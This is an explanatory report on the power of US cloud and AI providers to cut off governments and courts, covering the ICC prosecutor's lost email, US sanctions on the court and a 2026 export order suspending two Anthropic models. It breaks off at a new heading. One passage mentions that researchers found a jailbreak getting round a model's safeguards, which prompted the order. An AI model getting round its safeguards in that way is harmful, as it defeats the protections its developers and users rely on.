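# The Power of Cloud and AI Providers to Cut Off Governments and Courts

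## How can a cloud or AI provider cut off a government or a court?

Governments and courts used to keep their email and files on their own machines. Many now rent storage and software from a cloud provider, which runs them in its own data centres, and officials reach them over the internet. Artificial intelligence (AI) models are mostly supplied the same way, running on the provider's computers and sending back answers. There are few providers, and most are American. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about 70% of the EU cloud market. It estimates that Microsoft and Google probably supply more than 90% of the office software that European public bodies use.

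"Kill switch" is the popular name for a provider's ability to end a customer's access to a digital service, by its own choice or under government order. European politicians often mean something larger. Encompass, a publication on European affairs, describes their fear that Washington could turn off critical services such as cloud computing, and do massive economic damage, if Europe adopts digital policies that the US dislikes. Nothing on that scale has happened to Europe. The main cases since 2025 are narrower. They affected some of one defence ministry's subscriptions, two AI models, and the email of the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and genocide. The prosecutor lost his Microsoft email in 2025 after the US sanctioned him, and in October 2026 the US sanctioned the court itself.

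### What stops, and how soon

An imaginary ministry rents everything from one US provider: sign-in, email, document storage and an AI model that summarises files. All of it sits in one tenant, the ministry's separate area of the shared cloud, which holds its user accounts, data and settings.

Most of the provider's power to cut off a government or court comes from controlling sign-in. When an official logs in, the provider's identity service checks the password and issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that the mail, storage and AI services accept as proof of identity. A token commonly lasts about an hour, and the identity service then renews it without the official noticing. The provider can refuse to renew the token and can often revoke it sooner. It can also intervene at other points, with quite different effects. The timings below are typical, but a particular contract may differ.

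| What the provider disables | What stops | How soon | What the ministry keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | One official's mail, files and AI tools | Minutes to about an hour | Everyone else's service |
| The whole tenant | All sign-in, mail, storage and AI tools | Minutes to about an hour | Copies on laptops, outside backups, its own internet domain name |
| The licences | Paid functions, such as sending mail or editing documents | The same day, or weeks if the provider allows a grace period | Its data, until the provider deletes them |
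| The updates | Nothing at first | Weeks or months, as unrepaired security flaws pile up | Working software that grows less safe |
| The model access | Every request to the AI model | The next request | Its mail and documents, and any other model it can reach |

The customer also controls the first of these switches. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that Parliament's own digital service decides whether an MP's email works (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When a single mailbox stops working, either the provider or the customer may therefore have disabled it, which is why the ICC prosecutor's case became a dispute. There is less doubt when a whole tenant stops working, since a customer has little reason to lock out its entire staff.

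Losing the tenant can also lock the ministry out of software that Microsoft or Google didn't supply. If staff sign in to a European company's payroll program through the US provider, they lose access to it too, even if it runs on a European server. The technicians who would organise the recovery may also be unable to log in. New email is the easiest thing to recover, because the ministry owns its domain name and can direct incoming messages to another provider, perhaps within a day. It can recover old email only if somebody kept a copy outside the tenant.

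A halt to updates is easy to overlook because the software keeps running. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues single out the availability of security updates as a growing, long-term concern. If an attacker learns of a flaw that the provider has fixed for its other customers, the attacker can try to exploit it in the systems that did not get the update.

According to Raconteur, a business magazine, 54% of European companies could not operate for more than a day without their cloud service. Only 28% have a continuity solution for a cloud outage, and 24% have a plan for losing their usual AI tools. These figures cover companies, and a ministry or a court might do better or worse. They suggest that the length of notice matters more than almost any other detail of a cut-off, because an organisation could manage a rushed migration in a month but do almost nothing in an hour.

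### A cut-off is a different risk from the CLOUD Act

The power to stop a service is different from the power to read the data in it, though people often confuse the two when they argue about American providers. The power to read data comes largely from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets US authorities demand data held by US providers. The duty to hand over the data falls on the company, so it applies even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt.

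Encryption helps only if the provider does not manage the keys. If it does, US authorities could compel it to hand over the keys or the decrypted content, according to Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues. Microsoft acknowledged under oath in the French Senate in June 2025 that it could not guarantee complete immunity from such access, even for data in its European sovereign cloud, a service designed to limit foreign control.

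A foreign investigator can read a ministry's files without interrupting its work. The ministry may notice nothing, and the investigator has every reason to want the service to continue. Preventing disclosure also requires different defences from preventing a cut-off. If the ministry encrypts its files with keys that it alone holds, the provider can hand over only scrambled text, but it can still switch off the storage. A second copy with another company lets the ministry keep working after a switch-off but leaves the first copy as readable as before.

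*Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026), from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, lists the "kill switch" and "foreign snooping" as separate risks, but the two get confused in live debate. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee, asked how the UK could protect itself against US control of digital choke points, part of Milward's answer was that customers could add their own encryption. Encryption is a good defence against snooping, but it does not help a ministry whose provider has stopped serving it.

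### The provider enforces its own terms

A provider can start a cut-off on its own, without a court or government being involved. Cloud contracts include terms of service, and the provider is the first to decide whether a customer has broken them.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. *The Guardian* had reported on 6 August that an Israeli army unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store files of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid that use, and the company opened a review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of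 AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

According to Smith, Microsoft never opened the ministry's content. Its reviewers used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and relied on reporting by journalists whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see. A provider can therefore cut off a state without reading any of its files, which makes this power separate from the CLOUD Act problem. This method also means that the provider acts on partial evidence it has gathered itself about a customer's conduct.

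Many people who worry about kill switches probably approved of this one, but it relied on the same power. As Smith put it, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". The storage was in the Netherlands, but that did not affect Microsoft's ability to disable it.

### Sanctions forbid the service

A provider has much less choice under sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a US president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat to freeze the property of those he holds responsible and forbid dealings with them. Once a person or body is designated, meaning placed on a US sanctions list, Americans and US companies may not provide it with services. President Trump's executive order of 6 February 2025 against ICC officials is based on the 1977 Act.

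Benjamin Thorne, who teaches criminal law at the University of Reading, explains in JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* that the ban covers financial, material and technological services. It therefore applies to email accounts as well as bank loans. Violators can face twenty years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both. The US Treasury can also impose civil fines without proving that a company meant to break the rules.

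The fine alone would hardly matter to Microsoft, whose annual revenue Computer Weekly's *Data dive* puts at $281.7 billion. The threat of prison is more serious for the managers who approve contracts, and the rules are vague about what they may approve. Zoé Paris of the Coalition for the ICC, a network of civil society groups, told JusticeInfo that her colleagues ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean.

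If the US sanctions a judge but not the judge's court, the provider seems to have to close the judge's mailbox. It is less clear what it must do about a shared calendar, or a database in which the judge and forty colleagues read the same evidence. Because allowing too much risks prosecution, while forbidding too much risks an unhappy customer, providers overcomply, withdrawing more service than the sanctions require. Dutch ministers told their parliament in December 2025 that they had talked to the ICC's service providers about this danger. Thorne observes, however, that when the sanctions covered only eleven individuals, they complicated US technology companies' work with the court but did not end it.

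Switching to a provider outside the US does not fully protect a government or court, because the US can also impose secondary sanctions, which penalize non-American companies for dealing with a sanctioned person or body. A European provider with American customers or an American bank could lose them by serving a sanctioned government or court.

### Export controls stop the model

Export controls are government rules that restrict who abroad may receive a technology, including access to an AI model. Unlike sanctions, which target a person or body the government wants to isolate, export controls can target a product, so a foreign ministry may lose access to it without having done anything to prompt the restriction.

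On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21pm Washington time, the AI company Anthropic received such an order for its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

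In practice, everyone lost access, including Americans, whom the order's wording did not cover. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify each user's nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Computer Weekly noted that there was no exemption for allied governments and no appeals process. The order's wording covered even the non-American staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic's older models kept working, so a ministry that had built a tool on Fable 5 could fall back on one of those.

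The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found one that worked on Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that it had turned up only minor software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company obeyed anyway, and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

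The legal basis for the order is less certain than its effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department "inform" a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, about particular customers in China. It had never used one to shut out all foreigners, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of its kind. It is also debatable whether anything has been exported, because a person who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not the model itself.

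The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the government had used the time to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5, the stronger tool, came back first for US organisations, with international partners to follow.

By then the US government had also begun to limit access to new models before their broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in early July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis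 for the legal site Lawfare, notes that outsiders still could not tell in October whether the administration's unpublished framework for new models prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, a ministry could be denied a model it had never used, without any outage that others could notice.

### Why an open-weight model is harder to switch off

Users could lose access to Fable 5 in an evening because it is a hosted model. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on machines that Anthropic controls or rents. Every question from a user is a new request, which the provider can refuse.

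An open-weight model is one whose files are published, so that users can run it on their own machines. Once a ministry has downloaded the files, it can use the model without the developer, who has no way to disable it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control when they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at other choke points. A series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

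The protection depends on where the ministry runs the model. If it uses a rented American data centre, the provider can close the ministry's account and cut off access to the model running there. The ministry is much safer using its own hardware, though it probably bought that from a US designer too. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues note that companies such as Nvidia dominate the market for AI chips. An export ban on chips would prevent the ministry from expanding, but its existing machines would keep working. The developer also has no obligation to provide a better model next year, so the ministry can count only on the model it already holds, which may be enough for summarising files.

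### Would Washington use it against an ally?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman supplied the theory behind much of this worry in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state that has jurisdiction over a hub, and the laws and agencies to command the companies that run it, can coerce others by watching what passes through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect, or by denying access to it, which they called the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

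The theory fits the cloud well. The CLOUD Act is an example of the first effect, and the kill switch is an example of the second. The theory also explains why a friendly commercial relationship offers limited reassurance, since the power comes from the structure of the network and exists before anyone thinks of using it.

In the February hearing, Byrne raised much the same concern with Microsoft, saying that British public services depend on data centres in Virginia and that the US could use that against the UK if it chose. Milward replied mainly that technology is among America's greatest exports and Britain is a long-standing ally, so there was "very little argument" for cutting Britain off. He later added that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it willingly cut off customers.

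US providers have a strong commercial reason to avoid a general shutdown. European businesses spend about €264 billion a year on US cloud services and software, by an estimate that Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues cite, and a shutdown would risk losing that income permanently. Farrell and Newman expected that states that feared such coercion would try to leave the network. *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (CERRE, 2025) also suggests that a US suspension of cloud services may be very unlikely, but that it would have very significant economic effects.

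The MPs were not persuaded. "They were threatening to invade Greenland," Byrne answered. He said tariffs are the White House's weapon of choice today and asked who could say that it would not be suspended cloud services in the future. The comparison is fair, because tariffs also hurt the country that imposes them and Washington has imposed them on allies anyway. Another member, Charlie Maynard, challenged the assumption that Microsoft's interests would settle the matter, saying the US government has "a much bigger stick" over Microsoft than anyone else. Milward pointed to the company's promise to defend government customers in US courts, and to Azure Local, a product that can run some workloads disconnected for a time. Both are useful, but Microsoft would have little reason to offer them if the customers' fear were absurd.

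The Anthropic order came four months later and offers evidence for both sides of this exchange. Washington barred a leading American exporter from serving its two best models to foreigners, with immediate effect, so the US interest in exports does not guarantee foreign access. But the order was aimed at the models, made no demand of any foreign government, and lasted less than three weeks. It shows that the US can use the chokepoint, but it is poor evidence that the US would do so to pressure an ally.

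A provider that cut off a whole country would lose an enormous amount in sales, but this financial deterrent weakens quickly for smaller customers. The ICC's contract with the Chicago company Relativity for the software its prosecutors use to manage evidence is worth $2.5 million over five years, according to JusticeInfo. European businesses spend about that much on American cloud services and software every five minutes.

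## Who disconnected the ICC prosecutor's email in 2025?

Microsoft accepts that Karim Khan, then the ICC's chief prosecutor, lost his email account after the US sanctioned him. The dispute is over who disabled the account and how free the court was to keep it running.

### Why the US sanctioned Khan

The ICC dates from 2002 and has 125 member states. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, makes it a court of last resort for crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals (Quell, 2026, *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension*). A citizen of a non-member can therefore face charges for something done in a member state. The US signed the treaty but never ratified it.

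The court had already angered Washington by investigating US personnel in Afghanistan. In November 2024, a panel of its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged war crimes in Gaza. heise online's *Criminal Court* links the February 2025 sanctions to those warrants.

President Trump's executive order of 6 February 2025 accused the court of baseless actions against the US and Israel. It applied the usual asset freeze and ban on services to Khan, who was at first the only person on the list. (The court's member states removed him from office in July 2026 over sexual misconduct allegations, which he denies, as Associated Press' *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026) reports.)

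The order did not designate the court, so Microsoft could continue serving it. But the order contained no instructions for a mailbox that a lawful customer had given to a sanctioned person, and almost all of the later argument comes from that omission.

Less than three weeks after the order, Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) pointed out how much of the prosecutor's technology was tied to Microsoft. The three main partners in Project Harmony, his office's new system for managing evidence, were Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture, and Avanade, a company that Microsoft and Accenture founded together. If Microsoft had stopped serving the court, the prosecutor's office would have had to worry about far more than his email.

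### What court staff and Microsoft said in 2025

The story became public on 15 May 2025, when the Associated Press published *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* by its correspondent in The Hague (Quell, 2025). Citing ICC staffers, Quell wrote that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and forced him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment.

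Court staff are more reliable witnesses to the loss of Khan's email account than to its cause. Colleagues whose messages went unanswered would soon learn that the account was gone, but only an administrator or someone who took part in the talks with Microsoft would know who had disabled it.

Microsoft's first replies seemed to conflict. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites a report in the Belgian magazine Data News that Microsoft "strongly denied" blocking Khan's account and said the ICC had moved his email to Proton. But Microsoft also confirmed to iBestuur, a Dutch site on digital government, that a sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services. It did not say which account it meant, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*.

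In a two-sentence statement to Danish media on 28 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the ICC since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It added, "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC."

Microsoft has relied on this wording ever since. The first sentence mentions a "disconnection" but leaves unclear whether Microsoft or the court carried it out. The second is about the court as a customer, so Microsoft could have written it in good faith even if it had disabled Khan's account itself and left every other account running. That sentence doesn't contradict the main claim of the Associated Press report, though many readers took it as a denial.

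Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also told journalists in early June that the company's actions had in no way involved ending services to the ICC. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, he would not discuss the circumstances in which Khan lost access, and the court also declined to comment. Techzine reports that Microsoft refused to explain what it meant by "disconnection".

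Later that month, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had suspended the account. The company told them that the decision was made in consultation with the court and that it had since changed its policy. This was the closest Microsoft came in 2025 to saying it had a part in the decision.

According to the German business magazine WirtschaftsWoche, Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the company only provides a technical platform and that the customer decides which of its employees may use it. This likely explains the change. On this reading, Microsoft provides its service to the court, which then gives the prosecutor access, so Microsoft does not violate sanctions by leaving the prosecutor's mailbox active. Heise online and Techzine both write that Microsoft would "no longer" intervene in such cases.

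That phrase suggests that Microsoft did intervene in Khan's case, but it is a journalist's paraphrase, translated from German, so it is weak evidence on its own. The change of policy also makes more sense if the first decision was at least partly Microsoft's, because the company would have had less to change if the court had simply managed its own accounts. However, the new policy may have concerned only the advice Microsoft gives to customers with a sanctioned employee.

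The British and Dutch governments chose not to press for an answer. On 8 July 2025 the British government told Parliament that it understood Microsoft had strongly denied blocking the account and that further comment would be inappropriate (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025). The Netherlands, which hosts the court, was more careful. Two cabinet members told parliament on 1 July that it was not for them to confirm or deny reports about how other states' sanctions were carried out (Veldkamp and van Marum, *Beantwoording vragen van de leden Bontenbal, Krul en Boswijk (CDA)*, 2025).

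The Dutch MPs had also asked whether Microsoft had resisted the order. The ministers answered that American companies must judge for themselves how to deal with US sanctions law, and acknowledged that the US has jurisdiction over those companies. They condemned the sanctions and had raised them with the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. But they did not claim that Microsoft had acted unlawfully, or that the Netherlands, as the court's host state, could make Microsoft restore the account.

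### The evidence that Microsoft asked to correct

Microsoft gave its most definite account on 10 February 2026, a year after the order. Its vice-president Hugh Milward had been reassuring the British Business and Trade Committee about cloud cut-offs when Charlie Maynard asked him about Khan. Maynard did not believe that the Associated Press would have reported the loss of Khan's email if it had still been working. He took the case as proof that Microsoft would do what the US government told it to do.

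Milward replied that the US had sanctioned a single individual and that the court had known about all the discussions between itself, Microsoft and the US government. He added, "It was the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's." In its earlier statements, Microsoft had avoided this claim, saying instead that it had consulted the court.

He also mentioned the US government, whereas the statement of May 2025 had described contact only with the ICC. If Washington took part in the discussions, the court was dealing with a supplier that was also talking to the government that had imposed the sanctions, and the options it offered the court were not neutral technical ones.

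Another MP, Martin Wrigley, wasn't satisfied. He said Khan had no reason to give up his own account, so Microsoft must have had to follow the sanction, and Khan was cut off. Milward began his reply with "We did," then added that the ICC can switch its own users on and off. It is unclear how much he meant to concede. He may have agreed only that Microsoft had to respect the sanction, but even that fits poorly with his claim, a minute earlier, that the decision belonged to the court.

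Microsoft then withdrew from that position. It apologised for an "inaccuracy" in the evidence about its dealings with the ICC and asked for the record to be changed, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises a report by the technology news site The Register. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* also reports the request, quoting The Register. In August 2026 the committee's online transcript showed no correction to either answer.

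The apology matters because Milward's evidence was the best support for the view that the court had acted by its own choice. A company rarely corrects its spokesman in a way that makes the company look worse unless it has to. But admitting an inaccuracy about who made the decision does not amount to admitting that Microsoft disabled the account. The court's administrators may still have disabled it, but the court would have had less choice than Milward had suggested.

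### The reported ultimatum

The Dutch press has given another account of the court's decision, in which Microsoft told the court to suspend Khan or lose service for the whole organisation. Bert Hubert, a Dutch software expert and prominent critic of his country's dependence on American clouds, has endorsed this account.

His endorsement makes the story more technically credible, but he was not known to be a party to the talks. He had also criticised Microsoft from the start. NL Times' *Microsoft's ICC email block triggers Dutch concerns over dependence on U.S. tech* (2025) quotes him complaining that Microsoft had promised a few weeks earlier that this would never happen, "And now it happens anyway." He may have had the order of events wrong. Microsoft said its talks with the court began in February, and it made its promises to European customers at the end of April, so Khan could have lost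 his account before then.

The ultimatum is unproven, but the law makes it quite plausible. If Microsoft's lawyers believed in February 2025 that hosting Khan's mailbox counted as providing him with a service, they would have wanted it removed. If the court refused to remove it and Microsoft was unwilling to do so itself in the court's tenant, the safe course left for Microsoft was to stop serving the court. A lawyer could have explained this politely, and Microsoft could sincerely remember the meeting as a consultation while the court's representatives sincerely remembered it as a threat.

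Microsoft had other options. The US Treasury can license a service that sanctions would otherwise forbid, and it is unclear from Milward's account whether Microsoft asked for a licence. Microsoft could also have adopted in February the legal theory that its lawyers reportedly reached by June. It may still have made an ultimatum, but these options weaken any argument that the sanctions left it no choice.

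### Which accounts can be true together?

Most of the public statements are compatible with more than one version of events. The table compares them with the three likeliest versions.

| Statement | Microsoft disabled the account | The court disabled it by free choice | The court disabled it under an ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court staff: Microsoft cancelled Khan's address | True | False | True in effect |
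| Microsoft, May 2025: it never suspended services to the ICC | True of the court as a whole | True | True |
| Microsoft, June 2025: the decision followed consultation with the court | Can be true | True, but an odd way to put it | True, but leaves out the threat |
| Milward: the decision was the ICC's | False, unless the court asked for it | True | True only in a narrow sense |
| Microsoft, later: Milward's evidence contained an inaccuracy | Easy to explain | Hard to explain | Easy to explain |
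| Dutch press: suspend Khan or lose everything | Can be true, if the court gave in and Microsoft acted | False | True |

The middle version fits worst, and the ICC also had no obvious reason to cut off its own chief prosecutor to enforce penalties that it regarded as an attack on its work. The court is an international body in The Hague, and US sanctions law does not bind it as it binds an American company. The best explanation for this version is that managers might have closed the account to protect the technicians who maintained it, because the court's American employees remain subject to US law wherever they work. Managers might also have acted before Microsoft asked, to protect the rest of the service. The sanctions would still be the cause in either case.

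It is reasonably well established that Khan lost access to his Microsoft account after the February order and used Proton Mail instead, that Microsoft and the court discussed the matter from February onwards, and that Microsoft kept serving the rest of the court. Who disconnected the account remains in dispute, as does the ultimatum. Microsoft has not given the date the account stopped working.

It may be easier to establish who disabled the account than what Microsoft's representatives said in a meeting. Cloud tenants normally keep a log of changes that administrators make, so the court can probably find out whether one of its own staff disabled the account, if it kept the records. The log would not include what was said in the meeting, so somebody would have to publish the correspondence or testify about it.

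Who disabled Khan's account matters to other customers, even though it made no difference to him. Microsoft, for example, has promised European governments that it will fight suspension orders in court. Such a promise applies when somebody orders the provider to suspend a service. If the provider can instead persuade a customer to remove its own user, there may be no suspension to fight.

### Did the court's work halt?

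The Associated Press headlined Quell's May 2025 report with the claim that the sanctions had "halted" the tribunal's work. News sites repeated the claim, often next to the story of the lost email, so readers could easily conclude that Microsoft had stopped the tribunal's work by closing one account.

The report gave a broader explanation, and Belshaw's *The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor has lost access to his email* quotes longer extracts from it. Some non-governmental organisations had stopped working with the ICC, and the leaders of one would not answer emails from court officials. The court had warned its American staff that they risked arrest if they travelled to the US. It was "hamstrung" partly because it relies heavily on outside contractors, who were pulling back. Khan's loss of email was one of several difficulties, and the court could replace a mailbox faster than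 it could replace partners who were afraid to work with it.

Dutch officials were cautious about the claim. An internal briefing by the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Vragen over bericht Microsoft sluit e mail ICC zonder pardon af* (2025), refers to the "alleged" consequences of the sanctions and attributes the report of a near-standstill to the news agency. In their public answers of 1 July, the ministers said only that the sanctions affected the court's ability to function independently. By then the US had added four judges to the sanctions list.

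By early 2026 the effects of the sanctions were clearer. Benjamin Thorne, who studies the prosecutor's use of technology, told JusticeInfo that the office's work slowed in the first few months because staff did not know what might violate the sanctions. The court reportedly shut some of them out of entire case files. Much of the early effort went into planning for Microsoft's sudden departure, and Reuters reported that the court was backing up evidence in case that happened. But Thorne said the sanctions were not stopping investigations and had not "brought the court to a halt".

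The court's cases support him. It took custody of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, about a month after the order and two months before the Associated Press reported a halt. That case was still going ahead in July 2026, and Khan's removal that month did not interrupt it, according to *ICC ousts chief prosecutor Karim Khan over misconduct* (Valderama, 2026). Two of the sanctioned judges also vowed in The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026) that US reprisals would not affect the court's work, though judges in their position were unlikely to say otherwise.

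Any estimate of the damage has to allow for Khan's absence. He stepped aside in May 2025, within days of the first report about his email, while UN investigators examined the misconduct allegations. Later delays in the prosecutor's office could have come from the sanctions, his absence, or both. His disabled account can explain very little of what happened after he stepped aside.

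## What happened when US sanctions reached the whole court?

In 2025 Microsoft could treat a sanctioned official separately from the court that employed him, and it continued to serve the court. In October 2026 the US sanctioned the court itself, so Microsoft could no longer rely on that distinction to protect the service.

### From eleven officials to the court

After sanctioning Khan, the US sanctioned more court officials in four rounds and then the court itself. Each time, the Treasury gave Americans time to end their dealings with the newly sanctioned parties.

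| Date | Whom the US added | End of the wind-down period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges | 8 July 2025 |
| 20 August 2025 | Two deputy prosecutors and two judges | 19 September 2025 |
| 18 December 2025 | Two judges | 17 January 2026 |
| 18 August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and one other official | 17 September 2026 |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself | 7 April 2027 |

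The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued the licences that set the deadlines for individuals. *General License No. 1* (2025) covered the first group, and *General License No. 9* (2025), *General License No. 11* (2025) and *General License No. 12* (2026) followed.

Counting Khan, the US had sanctioned eleven officials by December 2025 and thirteen by September 2026. The State Department counts 17 persons in total, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a summary of that day's changes to the sanctions list. The four not in the table appear to be Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, and three Palestinian human rights groups.

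Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the sanctions list, described the effects in *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026), a report by the Dutch broadcaster EenVandaag. He booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American travel site, and lost the reservation twelve hours later. He said that email and car rental also run on American platforms, and he compared his life to the 1990s.

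Each additional person sanctioned also made it harder to provide services to the court. Benjamin Thorne warned in JusticeInfo that further designations could create a "web of sanctions" in which the prosecutor's staff would not know which activities were safe. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned in August 2026 that more measures might follow until the court could no longer target Americans.

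### Why Washington designated the court

When Rubio announced the designation, he said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that he promised to dismantle the court "piece by piece" until it no longer threatened Americans.

The sanctions stem from a real legal dispute, which the international lawyer Marc Weller sets out in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The US argues that an international court has no power over the citizens of a state that never accepted its jurisdiction. The Rome Statute lets the court prosecute crimes committed in member states, whatever the nationality of the accused. The US objects to this rule because it exposes American soldiers serving in those states to prosecution.

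In a case about Myanmar, the court compared itself to the United Nations, which also claims some authority over states that did not found it. Weller calls this argument "somewhat daring". He finds it simpler and stronger to argue that, since any state may already try a foreigner for genocide or grave war crimes, a group of states should be able to pool that power in a common court. The US replies that its forces are uniquely exposed because they deploy around the world for public purposes. Weller finds this less persuasive after US operations against Iraq, Venezuela and Iran.

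### What the designation forbids

The designation freezes any property of the court that is in the US or held by Americans, who must report it to OFAC. It also bars US citizens, companies and banks from dealing with the court unless a licence allows it. DAWN (2026), an American human rights group that is suing the government over the sanctions, says Americans risk twenty years in prison if they represent a victim, submit evidence or handle the court's payroll.

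The Treasury published four licences on the same day, and OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) gives their titles. General License 13 authorises "certain transactions" with the court. The others cover telecommunications and enterprise software (14), pension payments (15), and some dealings related to detainees (16).

The court has been on the sanctions list since 9 October 2026, but the licences hold back much of the effect. News reports usually say that the sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027. That date is 180 days after the designation, whereas individual officials' suppliers had about 30 days. General License 13 probably contains the April deadline, because the other three licences cover narrower subjects.

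The licence for Akane shows how a wind-down usually works. Until the deadline, a company could do whatever was ordinarily necessary to end its existing dealings with her, but it had to put any money it owed her into a blocked account. A software company could presumably have returned her files, closed her subscription and paid any refund into that account. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, likewise describes the six months as time for American businesses to end their ties with the court.

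European companies have to plan for April too. EenVandaag reports that the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which pays the court's salaries, may close the court's accounts because companies that work with the court after the deadline risk fines in the billions. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, the registrar who runs the court's administration, did not blame the banks and insurers. He said that commercial companies do not exist to carry geopolitical risk, and that the states that created the court must keep it working.

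### The exemption for American software

Quell wrote on 9 October that the sanctions cut the court off from US technology companies. That claim was too broad, because the Treasury had exempted at least some telecommunications and software, as the title of General License 14 shows.

The exemption may be very broad. According to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that American companies could continue to provide, develop and maintain enterprise software for the court under a licence with no end date. The newspaper named Google, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose services the court could keep using. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the ICC has issued an arrest warrant for President Putin, so its summary deserves some caution. But the title of the Treasury's own document supports the main point.

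If the summary is right, Washington had its clearest opportunity yet to cut off an international court's cloud services and chose not to. A State Department spokesperson told de Volkskrant that sanctions often include exemptions that serve US economic and security interests, which is a plausible motive here. A source told JusticeInfo that states sympathetic to the court had been warning Washington that sanctions on the whole court would also hurt American companies. Keeping the court as a customer of an American provider also leaves the court's data within reach of US demands, though there is no sign that this was the reason.

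The spokesperson added that the exemption did not mean a softer stance and that the restrictions could tighten again. Even if the court has not lost any services, it is in a weaker position than before, because American companies now need permission to serve it, permission that the Treasury can withdraw.

The scope of "enterprise software" is also unclear. It surely includes email and word processing for an organisation. The licence's definitions determine whether it also includes a hosted evidence database, new AI tools or a mailbox for Akane, who is personally under sanctions. A cautious supplier might decline to provide any service that the licence does not clearly cover.

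### What the court ran on

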